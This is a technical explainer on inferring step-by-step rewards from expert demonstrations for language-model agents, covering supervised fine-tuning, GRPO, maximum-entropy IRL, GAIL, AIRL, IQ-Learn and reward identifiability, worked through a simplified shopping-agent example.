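# Inferring step-by-step rewards from expert demonstrations for language-model agents, compared with training on outcomes alone

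## Agents, steps and rewards

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. It might search a website, edit a program or run a command, and a single task can take dozens of such actions. Training an agent requires some signal about which actions were good, but most records of agent tasks contain little of it. They have either one score for the finished task or an unscored transcript of an expert doing it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses expert transcripts to infer a reward function, a rule for scoring actions under which the expert's choices are optimal or nearly so. IRL is attractive for agents because it can provide a score for every step when the data contains none.

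### The task as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. It treats a task as a decision process. An agent in state s picks an action a, and the environment returns an observation o, which leads to a new state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model.

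The state takes a little care. An agent on a shopping site sees one page at a time and never the whole catalogue, so part of the environment stays hidden from it. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, and Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, both define the state as the history so far:

sₜ = (instruction, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The agent's earlier output is therefore part of its state, and a muddled message at turn 3 is still in the model's context at turn 30.

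A "step" can mean a single token or a whole turn, depending on which one counts as an action. A token is a unit of text that may be a whole word or a fragment such as "-ing", and a turn is a complete message or command. Choudhury treats the two as nested decision processes, with tokens inside turns. Within a message, the next state is the old state plus one token. Between messages, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out, a whole block of text from the environment arrives at once, which makes it harder to train a model that estimates values token by token. The environment also does nothing until a command is complete, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts a turn's reward on its last token and zero on the others. Even a reward for every turn therefore doesn't show which tokens in the message contributed to it.

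### Return, value and advantage

The step reward r(s,a) is the score for one action in one situation. The return from step t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that work on language models commonly sets γ to 1, so that the return is a plain sum. If the only reward is an outcome reward at the end, every step in the trajectory then has the same return, namely the final score.

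The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy starting in s. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average action in s.

For example, *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowdworkers. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size and colour, and finally clicks "Buy", which ends the task and produces the only reward. The reward is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, scaled down if the item is the wrong kind of product.

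A simplified version of the task has two turns and an all-or-nothing score. A customer wants waterproof black-and-blue sneakers under a certain price. The agent first makes either a precise search naming those features or a vague one, such as "shoes", and then buys the right item or the wrong one. Either search can lead to the right purchase, but the precise search makes it more likely. V at the start is the agent's overall chance of buying the right pair, and Q for the precise search is that chance after the agent enters the precise query. The precise search therefore has a positive advantage, and the vague one has a negative advantage. These values depend on the policy. If an agent ignores the results and always buys the same wrong product, the precise search has no advantage.

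| Action | Step reward paid by the store | Action value Q | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise search | 0 | high | positive |
| Vague search | 0 | lower, but above 0 | negative |
| Right purchase after a precise search | 1 | 1 | small, positive |
| Right purchase after a vague search | 1 | 1 | large, positive |

The literature uses "process reward" for all three columns. Choudhury defines a process reward model, a trained model that scores steps, as a Q-function, and then asks whether it should predict advantages instead, since it is used to rank candidate actions against one another. *AgentPRM* (2025), a separate method that shares its name with one of Choudhury's, also trains on action values but is designed so that the score reflects progress from one step to the next as well. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) separates the quantities, computing a Q-value at each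 step and deriving the process reward from it. In mathematical reasoning, the term often refers to a more local judgment of whether each step is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes labels of this kind and adds that a correct step, such as a valid deduction, may not put the model on the right path.

The distinction matters because the two quantities have different uses. Step rewards are meant to be added up, but action values are not, because each already includes the rewards from all later steps. An agent trained to maximise the sum of its action values could gain by making one more pointless search. When two papers report that "process rewards" helped, it is worth checking which quantity the term refers to in each.

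### What the two kinds of record leave out

An outcome-only dataset for the shopping task is a set of attempts, each with a score. In one attempt, the agent might search precisely but buy the wrong sneakers and score 0. In another, it might search vaguely but buy the right sneakers and score 1. The dataset contains both good and bad behaviour and records which attempts worked, but not which step was responsible. Anyone who saw only these two attempts would conclude that vague searches are better.

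An expert dataset, by contrast, shows a precise search followed by the right purchase, over and over, with no scores. Vague searches and the results pages they produce never appear, so the data doesn't show how much worse a vague search would have been, or whether the expert's precision mattered or was just habit. "Expert" is also a relative term. Yao and colleagues trained 13 workers and designated the best seven as experts, and those experts met every requirement on just under 60% of tasks, so a method that assumes near-optimal demonstrations is making a strong assumption about this data.

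Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Novice to Expert* that agent datasets usually include only a final evaluation, with no values for individual steps. They add that human annotators also struggle to judge how much each step contributed to the result.

### Copying the expert

The simplest way to use expert demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs no reward and is called behaviour cloning in the older literature. SFT makes the expert's tokens as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(expert's token | everything before it). For agents, Deng and colleagues compute this sum over the action tokens only and mask the environment's text, which the agent does not write. The expert may be a person, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that it may also be a stronger model.

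SFT gives a signal on every token, but only in states that the expert reached. For a shopping agent, those states don't include the results page of a vague search. If the agent does make a vague search, it must choose from a page unlike anything in its training data, and a second mistake becomes more likely.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the copy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and the loss at each of a task's T steps is at most 1, the copy's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. This is because the copy has T chances to leave the expert's path, each with probability about ε, and after leaving it may go wrong on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the bound is 25 extra mistakes.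 If one error did not lead to others, the expected number would be 0.5.

That is a worst case, and later theory gives tighter bounds. If a task gives a single final score between 0 and 1, the same kind of argument shows error growing in proportion to T, not T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the error need not grow with task length if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the training loss is the logarithmic one that SFT uses, and the family of models is not too complex and includes one that matches the expert exactly. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the copy and the expert did not widen on longer tasks.

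The assumption that the model can match the expert is weak for language-model agents, because small models often learn from much larger ones. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no model in the family matches the expert, error can again grow with the length of the sequence, even when the family contains a much better model than the one next-token training finds.

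Measurements on software agents are consistent with this. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares a stronger expert model with students of 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on its transcripts. The students and the expert ran on the same ten programming problems, and the history at each turn was converted into a numerical vector. The distance between student and expert histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept climbing, while the distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low. A greater distance does not necessarily mean failure, since a student could take a different route to a good fix. Li and colleagues measured decisions more directly, by comparing the student's token probabilities with the teacher's in situations the student had reached. During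 SFT, the gap fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10, then crept back up to about 0.126 later in training.

One remedy is to ask the expert what it would do in the states the student reaches and train the student on the answers, as in Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm. In Li and colleagues' version for software agents, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the tasks they could run from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 22.9% with SFT. However, DAgger needs an expert that can be queried during training, so it can't be used with a fixed set of demonstrations alone. A reward function inferred from those demonstrations can be applied to any state the agent reaches, although its scores for states outside the demonstrations are extrapolations.

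### Learning from the outcome

Outcome-only training does not use an expert. The agent produces its own trajectories, or rollouts, a checker scores each one at the end, and training raises the probability of the actions in the higher-scoring ones. Because the agent learns from states it reaches itself, this method avoids the mismatch that occurs in SFT.

The underlying rule is the policy gradient. It changes the model's parameters in the direction given by the average, over rollouts, of

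Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Q(sₜ,aₜ)

which amounts to pushing up the probability of each action in proportion to its value. Putting the advantage in place of Q leaves the average direction unchanged and reduces the noise. The true Q is unknown, though, so practical methods work with an estimate. Some train a second model, a critic, to predict V.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i with score Rᵢ receives the advantage

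Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the basic form, every token of the attempt gets this same number. Suppose four shopping attempts cover every combination of a precise or vague search and a right or wrong purchase. The two with the right purchase succeed, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The right purchase earns +1 both times and the wrong purchase earns −1 both times. But the precise search earns +1 once and −1 once, and so does the vague search, so the agent learns nothing about searching from this group. Over many groups, precise searches will appear in successful attempts more often and so earn more credit on average, but the noise in uniform credit means the agent needs extra attempts to learn this.

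The more turns a task takes, the more actions share the same final score. *PBSD* (2026) writes out the GRPO gradient for a multi-turn search agent and calls the outcome a weak and noisy guide to whether any one turn helped. *DRACO* (2026) identifies the same limitation. It keeps GRPO's group comparison but replaces the single multiplier with one for each step, so step scores can be added to the existing method with few changes. Deciding how much each step contributed to the return is called credit assignment, and it has become a research area of its own. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counted 56 core credit-assignment methods for language models by the end of July 2026, 31 of them for agents or for a mix of agents and reasoning.

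GRPO also has difficulty when tasks are hard. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GRPO moved the 4-billion-parameter model only from 11.2% to 11.6%, while SFT on a stronger model's transcripts reached 22.9%. The gap shows why people with access to demonstrations are reluctant to ignore them, but it is weak evidence about outcome-only training in general, because GRPO trained on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty and SFT drew on a pool of 2,338.

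### Where step scores come from

People can score steps by hand. Yang and colleagues trace large-scale hand scoring to PRM800K, a dataset in which annotators graded each step of written reasoning, and much of the later work they survey tries to avoid the expense. A program can instead sample several continuations from a given step and count how many succeed, which estimates Q from outcomes. The remaining source is demonstrations, which Deng and colleagues' StepAgent and Choudhury's InversePRM both use. They compare the expert's actions with the agent's own and train a scorer on the difference, without anyone labelling a step.

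A fair test of whether step rewards inferred from demonstrations train a better agent than outcomes alone has to start both agents from the same demonstrations and change only the reward they train on afterwards. Demonstrations are extra information that SFT can already use, so if only one agent has seen them and it performs better, the whole gain may come from copying the expert.

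## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Every IRL method compares the expert's behaviour with some alternative, because a good choice is one that is better than something else, and a demonstration alone can't show that. The methods differ mainly in where the alternative comes from and how much computation it takes to produce.

### The original problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest case the reward R(s) depends only on the state, so one action can beat another only by leading to better states. The expert's action a₁ is optimal in state s if

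Σ P(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)  for every other action a

Here P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, V is the state value under the expert's policy, and the sums run over all next states. V is a linear function of the rewards, so the inequalities are linear in R, and a standard solver can find rewards that satisfy them.

Many different rewards make the expert's behavior optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an explainer, describes how Ng and Russell chose among them. They scored each reward by the total gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best one, subtracted a penalty for the size of the rewards, and took the reward with the highest score.

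Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms also require the expert's entire policy, including what the expert would do in states that never appear in the demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) works from demonstrations instead, by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a shopping agent, the features might be "the query names the colour" or "the item is under the price limit". An agent whose average feature totals match the expert's then earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights.

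Later methods build on the same comparison, which they write as a game between two optimisations:

max over r, min over π:  E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The first two terms are the expected returns of the expert and of an agent with policy π. The outer optimisation finds the reward that gives the expert the largest lead, and the inner one finds the policy that does best under that reward. If the expert still leads after the inner optimisation, the reward favours the expert over every other policy. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the expected sum of −log π(a|s) over the steps, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over several actions. The penalty ψ(r) limits the size of the rewards, since otherwise doubling every reward would double any lead the expert had.

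*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses this form of the game. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses costs, which are negative rewards, so its signs are reversed. Ho and Ermon also point out that solving the game directly takes a lot of computation, because the inner optimisation is a complete reinforcement-learning problem that has to be solved again each time the reward changes. With a language model, that would mean a full training run for every adjustment to the reward.

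### Maximum entropy and the sum over all trajectories

Real experts are inconsistent, and often no single reward makes their behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating demonstrations as samples from a probability distribution. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's average features. They chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. When the environment is deterministic, the probability of a trajectory τ with total reward r(τ) is

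P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z,  where Z is the sum of exp(r(τ′)) over every possible trajectory τ′

Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and an extra 0.69 of reward (log 2) makes a trajectory twice as likely. Learning the reward is now ordinary statistics: adjust it until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. The gradient of their average log-likelihood is

E_expert[∇r(τ)] − E_model[∇r(τ)]

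which is the expert's average minus the model's. If the expert names the colour in 90% of searches and the current model predicts 60%, the weight on that feature goes up in proportion to the 0.3 difference. It stops moving when the two averages agree.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments and 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

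The paper also has a small example that explains how value works in this family of methods. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a road before they fork. A model that picks each turn according to the best route beyond it sees two equally good roads out of A, so it gives the routes 50%, 25% and 25%. The maximum-entropy model gives each of them a third. It can do so one turn at a time because the value of a junction takes in all the routes onward:

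V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

This is the "soft" state value, with the expert's randomness β set to 1. The fork has two good exits, so its value is higher by log 2, and the expert is twice as likely to take the shared road as the other one. The resulting policy, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), is the soft-optimal expert that most later work assumes. This expert is more likely to choose better actions but not certain to.

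Z is manageable on a road map. Ziebart and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the destination, state by state, without listing the routes. This works because different routes pass through the same junctions. The shortcut doesn't work for text, because the state is the whole history and two different messages never lead to the same state. Zeng and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, so a message of ten tokens could take about 10⁵¹ forms.

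Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, a method for language-model reasoning, get round this with importance sampling, which earlier work had used in robotics. They let the model being trained produce rollouts and correct for the fact that these come from the wrong distribution. Each rollout gets the weight

w = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ)

where π(τ) is the probability that the current policy gave to its own choices. The environment's probabilities appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel out, so nobody needs to know them. The model average in the gradient becomes a weighted average over rollouts.

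For example, suppose the current reward is the same for a precise search and a vague one, but the agent searches precisely only 20% of the time. In five rollouts, one is precise and four are vague. If exp(r) is 1 for both kinds of search, the precise rollout has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each vague one has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The four vague rollouts also total 5, so the two kinds of search count equally, as the reward implies.

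The correction is less reliable for long outputs. π(τ) is a product of one probability per token, so small differences at each token multiply into large differences between weights, and a few rollouts can dominate the average. Wu and colleagues calculate the weights as logarithms, normalise them within each batch and use the average reward per token in the reward model's loss. Their algorithm also checks each rollout's final answer and computes the weight for those that failed. Outcome scores therefore affect the learned reward, which matters when comparing rePIRL with outcome-only training.

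### Rewards from a discriminator

Ho and Ermon instead asked what policy results from running IRL and then training an agent with reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. A policy's occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. They proved that the resulting policy is the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, apart from a bonus for entropy. The penalty ψ determines how closeness is measured, and with no penalty the match is exact.

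Matching the expert's state-action counts exactly is a bad goal when data is limited. A few hundred demonstrations leave almost every state-action pair with a count of zero, and an agent that matched those counts could never do anything the demonstrations missed. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that gives a smoother measure of the distance between the agent's behavior and the expert's, one that a classifier can estimate. The resulting method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

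The classifier, or discriminator, looks at a state and an action and outputs D(s,a), the estimated probability that the expert produced them. Its training maximises

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

Here a high D means "expert", as in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), but the convention varies between papers. In the version for text in Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, a low D means "expert".

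In each training cycle, the agent produces rollouts, the discriminator trains on them and the demonstrations, and the agent takes a reinforcement-learning step using the discriminator's output as its reward. The policy only has to improve a little before the reward changes again, so the inner loop no longer needs a full training run.

For any one state-action pair, suppose the expert's share of the data is p and the agent's is q. The discriminator's objective at that point is p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

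D* = p / (p + q)

A natural reward is log D* − log(1 − D*), which simplifies to log(p/q). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives both results.

The opening turn of the shopping task is small enough to work through by hand. Treat it as a single state with two actions, and suppose the expert makes a precise search 90% of the time and a vague one 10% of the time, while the untrained agent does each half the time. Then

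D*(precise) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64  
D*(vague) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17

The rewards are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for the precise search and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for the vague one. The agent's average reward is −0.51, so the advantages are +1.10 and −1.10. A policy-gradient step makes precise searches more likely, and no one has had to score a search. The discriminator then trains again, and the rewards change as the agent does:

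| Agent's chance of a precise search | D*(precise) | D*(vague) | Reward for precise | Reward for vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.17 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 | +0.12 | −0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.67 | −0.05 | +0.69 |

When the agent matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than guess and the reward vanishes. If the agent searches precisely more often than the expert, say 95% of the time, the reward favours vague searches because the discriminator measures resemblance to the expert. Precise searches still lead to more correct purchases, so an outcome reward would keep favouring them until the agent always searched precisely. GAIL can therefore bring an agent up to an expert's level, but the discriminator doesn't reward it for going beyond that.

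The formula also does not separate good actions from bad ones after a mistake the expert never makes. If the expert never makes a vague search, p is zero for every action on the results page that such a search produces, so the best discriminator scores them all 0, whether the agent recovers and buys the right sneakers or buys the wrong ones. A real discriminator is a neural network and may well score the two purchases differently, but only by generalising from similar pages, since the expert's data contains nothing about this choice.

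GAIL does not automatically give a reward for each step either. In the text version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the discriminator scores a prompt together with the whole response. To reward individual turns, the discriminator has to take individual turns as input, as it does in StepAgent.

### A reward that outlasts the training

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward they could keep and reuse after training, which GAIL's discriminator can't provide if it ends up at 0.5 everywhere. Their method, AIRL, restricts the discriminator to the form

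D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

AIRL plugs in the agent's own probability π(a|s), which is known, and learns only f. In the shopping example, the best discriminator has exp(f) equal to the expert's probability, so f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for the precise search and log 0.1 = −2.30 for the vague one. Neither value depends on the agent. The reward passed to the agent is still log D − log(1 − D), which now equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s). When the agent gives each search a probability of 50%, the rewards are +0.59 and −1.61, the same as before. The second term, −log π(a|s), changes with the agent and acts as an entropy bonus.

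In tasks with many states, f settles at log π_expert(a|s) once the agent behaves like the expert. For a soft-optimal expert, this equals the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). It is a valid score for each step, but Fu and colleagues call it "entangled" because it depends on how the training environment works. If an expert always opens a shop's left-hand menu to find shoes, f gives that click a high score. After a redesign moves shoes to the right-hand menu, f steers the agent to the wrong menu. A reward for reaching the correct product page would still be useful.

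Their remedy is to split f again:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms absorb potential shaping, the part of a reward that can change without changing the best policy, leaving g as the reusable reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, then at the ideal solution g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the state value plus a constant. Kang adds that training must reach the exact solution and that the environment must connect its states in a way that lets g and h be separated. If g can depend on the action, the ambiguity between reward and shaping returns.

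These conditions suit simulated robots better than language models. A language-model agent's state contains every action it has taken, so a reward that depends only on the state can still depend on those actions. Restricting g to the state therefore rules out very little.

AIRL also has the practical difficulties of adversarial training. The discriminator and the policy train alternately against each other, and Kang notes that this process can fail to converge or can settle on a poor solution. Fu and colleagues report that they score single steps because applying the same kind of discriminator to whole trajectories gave estimates so noisy that the agent learned very poorly.

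### Learning the action value directly

The adversary exists because the game has two unknowns, the reward and the policy. Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn reduces these to one. For a soft-optimal policy, the action value satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

in which V is the log-sum formula from the maximum-entropy section. Moving a term across gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

So any function Q implies a reward. It also implies a policy, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which is already the best response to that reward, and the inner optimisation disappears. What remains is to choose Q to maximise

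J(Q) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ φ(Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γE[V(sₜ₊₁)])] − E[V(s₀)]

The expression inside φ is the implied reward for the expert's step, so the first term raises the rewards along the demonstrations. The second term lowers the value of the starting state, which stops the method from raising Q everywhere. The function φ applies the penalty on rewards. One choice, φ(x) = x − x²/4, discourages extreme values.

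Garg and colleagues proved that this objective is concave in Q, so it has a single peak, and there is no adversary to train against. The proof applies when Q is a table whose values can each be set independently. The guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network, although training one function is still simpler than balancing two.

In the shopping example, with no later steps and φ(x) = x, the objective is 0.9 Q(precise) + 0.1 Q(vague) − V. It is highest whenever Q(precise) exceeds Q(vague) by log 9, or 2.20. AIRL's f had the same gap (−0.11 against −2.30), but IQ-Learn finds it without any rollouts. The objective determines only the gap, because adding 5 to both values leaves the objective unchanged.

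### Supervised fine-tuning as a special case

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is a form of IQ-Learn under three assumptions. First, future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Second, each action is a token and the next state is the old text plus that token, so the possible texts form a deterministic tree. Third, the penalty is linear (φ(x) = x), which amounts to no extra penalty on the rewards.

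Under these assumptions, the IQ-Learn objective for an expert text of H tokens is the average over demonstrations of

Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

where the sum runs over the H tokens. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) inside the sum splits it in two:

Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + Σₜ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

In the second sum, each V cancels with the next term's, leaving V(s₀) − V(s_H). The value at the end of the text, V(s_H), is zero because nothing remains to earn, and V(s₀) cancels with the last term of the objective. The first sum is all that is left. Since Q − V is the log-probability that the policy gives to a token, the objective becomes

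Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

and maximising this is exactly what SFT does.

The assumptions about discounting and determinism matter less than the third, the linear penalty, which turns IQ-Learn into copying. Kang derives the same equality for discounted tasks with random environments, provided the averages are exact. With a curved φ, the penalty applies to the implied reward, which includes the value of the next state, so the scores in neighbouring states constrain one another. IQ-Learn uses the environment's behaviour in this way, and SFT has no equivalent mechanism.

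Li, Vu and colleagues then read a token reward out of the fine-tuned model. With γ = 1, the value equation rearranges to

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

so the model's log-probability for a token is a reward plus potential shaping. Every token in a response gets a score, and the only ingredient is a model that most training pipelines produce anyway. SFT fixes only the left-hand side, however, and leaves open how that total divides between r and V.

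A more basic limit is that training an agent on the implicit reward log π_SFT, with the usual entropy bonus at full strength, only reproduces π_SFT, the model that supplied the reward. The objective is the expected sum of log π_SFT − log π over the agent's tokens, where π is the agent's policy, and it is highest when π equals π_SFT. Any improvement has to come from changing this setup, for instance by weakening the entropy bonus so that the agent concentrates on the responses already most likely under π_SFT.

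*Beyond Imitation* does change the recipe. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short responses: ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each total −6.9, and twenty total −13.9. Li, Vu and colleagues instead use

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. A token scores well if the second half of the training made it more likely. In one worked illustration, they altered a correct wage calculation so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. The agent they trained on r̂ beat the SFT model on tests of instruction following.

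The paper also bounds the error in the reward, which stays small if the policy is close to the expert's. This bound requires a strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards everywhere, whereas the equivalence with SFT requires a linear one. The two results together therefore don't guarantee that rewards taken from an SFT model are accurate.

Recovering r is more complicated for agents because the environment's replies may vary. After a search, for example, the next state includes the results page, so recovering r requires averaging V over the pages the search could have returned, but a recorded demonstration contains only one of them.

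### What each method needs

Some methods need only a fixed set of demonstrations, while others also need the agent to keep producing new attempts. For reasoning tasks, the language model can produce these attempts by itself, because the next state is just the text so far. Agent tasks also require a live website, code repository or simulator that can respond to actions the expert never took.

*Aligning Human and AI Systems* (Zeng, 2025) describes training a world model on recorded transitions, then running IRL inside it instead of in the live environment. For a shopping agent, the world model would have to predict the pages that follow searches no one had recorded. Kang points out that errors in the world model carry over into the inferred reward and are hard to avoid in high-dimensional environments.

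| Method | Expert data | New rollouts while inferring the reward | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's first two algorithms | the expert's whole policy | no | known transition probabilities |
| Maximum entropy, exact sum | demonstrations | no | known transitions and a manageable number of states |
| Maximum entropy, importance sampling | demonstrations | yes | live access for agents |
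| GAIL and AIRL | demonstrations | yes, after every policy update | live access for agents |
| IRL with a world model | demonstrations and other recorded transitions | simulated | replaced by the world model |
| IQ-Learn, offline version | demonstrations with the state after each action | no | none |
| SFT read as IQ-Learn | demonstrations | no | none |

The last two rows look the least demanding because they cover only the inference of the reward. Training an agent on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning still takes rollouts, so it requires the same environment as training on outcomes. But the inferred reward can score those rollouts without a checker to verify whether the task succeeded.

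## What demonstrations and outcomes leave undetermined

With unlimited demonstrations, any of these methods could learn exactly how the expert behaves, but not exactly which step rewards the expert was pursuing, because many different rewards produce the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data leaves only one candidate. Step rewards are therefore not identifiable from demonstrations, and final scores don't determine them either.

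### Sources of the ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why the reward can't be determined from the behaviour of an expert who always takes the best action. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Second, rescaling a reward or adding the same number everywhere doesn't change which choices are best, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same preferences. Third, two rewards that express different preferences may make the same behaviour optimal in the one environment where the expert acted. Amin and Singh regard only this third kind of ambiguity as important, and it is also the only kind that further observation can remove.

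That analysis covers tasks that never end. Most agent tasks can end early, and in those tasks, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behavior is best. Adding 1, for example, would reward the agent for taking extra steps.

A soft-optimal expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), so its action frequencies show how much better one action is than another, while a perfect expert's choices show only which is best. In a deterministic environment, a constant reward would make all trajectories of the same length equally likely, so a clear preference among them rules out a constant reward. Doubling β and every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations determine the scale of the rewards only if β is known.

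Potential shaping is a less obvious source. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if every move from state s to state s′ earns an extra

v(s) − γv(s′)

where v is any function of the state. The agent pays γv(s′) on entering a state and gets the same amount back, after discounting, when it leaves. A shopping agent could receive a bonus of 5 for opening a results page and a charge of 5 on its purchase, and its best plan would not change. This holds in every environment, provided the extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

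In practice, demonstrations also provide little information about actions that never appear in them. A soft-optimal expert takes every action occasionally, but a real dataset may be too small to include the rare ones. An expert who searches vaguely 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never doing so in 100 demonstrations. A dataset with no vague searches could just as easily come from an expert who searches vaguely 0.01% of the time. With β = 1, the log-probability of a vague search is −4.6 for the first expert and −9.2 for the second.

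### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of rewards compatible with a soft-optimal expert in a known environment. Suppose the expert's policy π gives every action some probability. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then π is soft-optimal for the reward

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

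and v is the soft state value under that reward. Every compatible reward has this form.

The expert's policy π is soft-optimal for the reward r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], whatever the function v. Adding γE[v(s′)] to this reward gives the action value, Q(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft state value, β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β), equals v(s) because the expert's probabilities sum to 1. The soft-optimal probability of action a is therefore exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/β), which is π(a|s). Conversely, any reward that makes π soft-optimal satisfies β log π = Q − V, where V is its soft state value, and substituting Q = r + γE[V(s′)] gives the same formula with v = V. The argument requires unique state values, which a discount factor below 1 or a fixed end to the task guarantees.

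Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since its probabilities sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, the value of v in each state.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives r = β log π(a|s), the log-probability reward that an SFT model provides. This reward belongs to the family, but it describes an expert who never looks ahead, because every state has the same value and only the current step matters. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an expert. A shopper may well search because searching brings up a better results page, but the reward with v = 0 credits the search itself.

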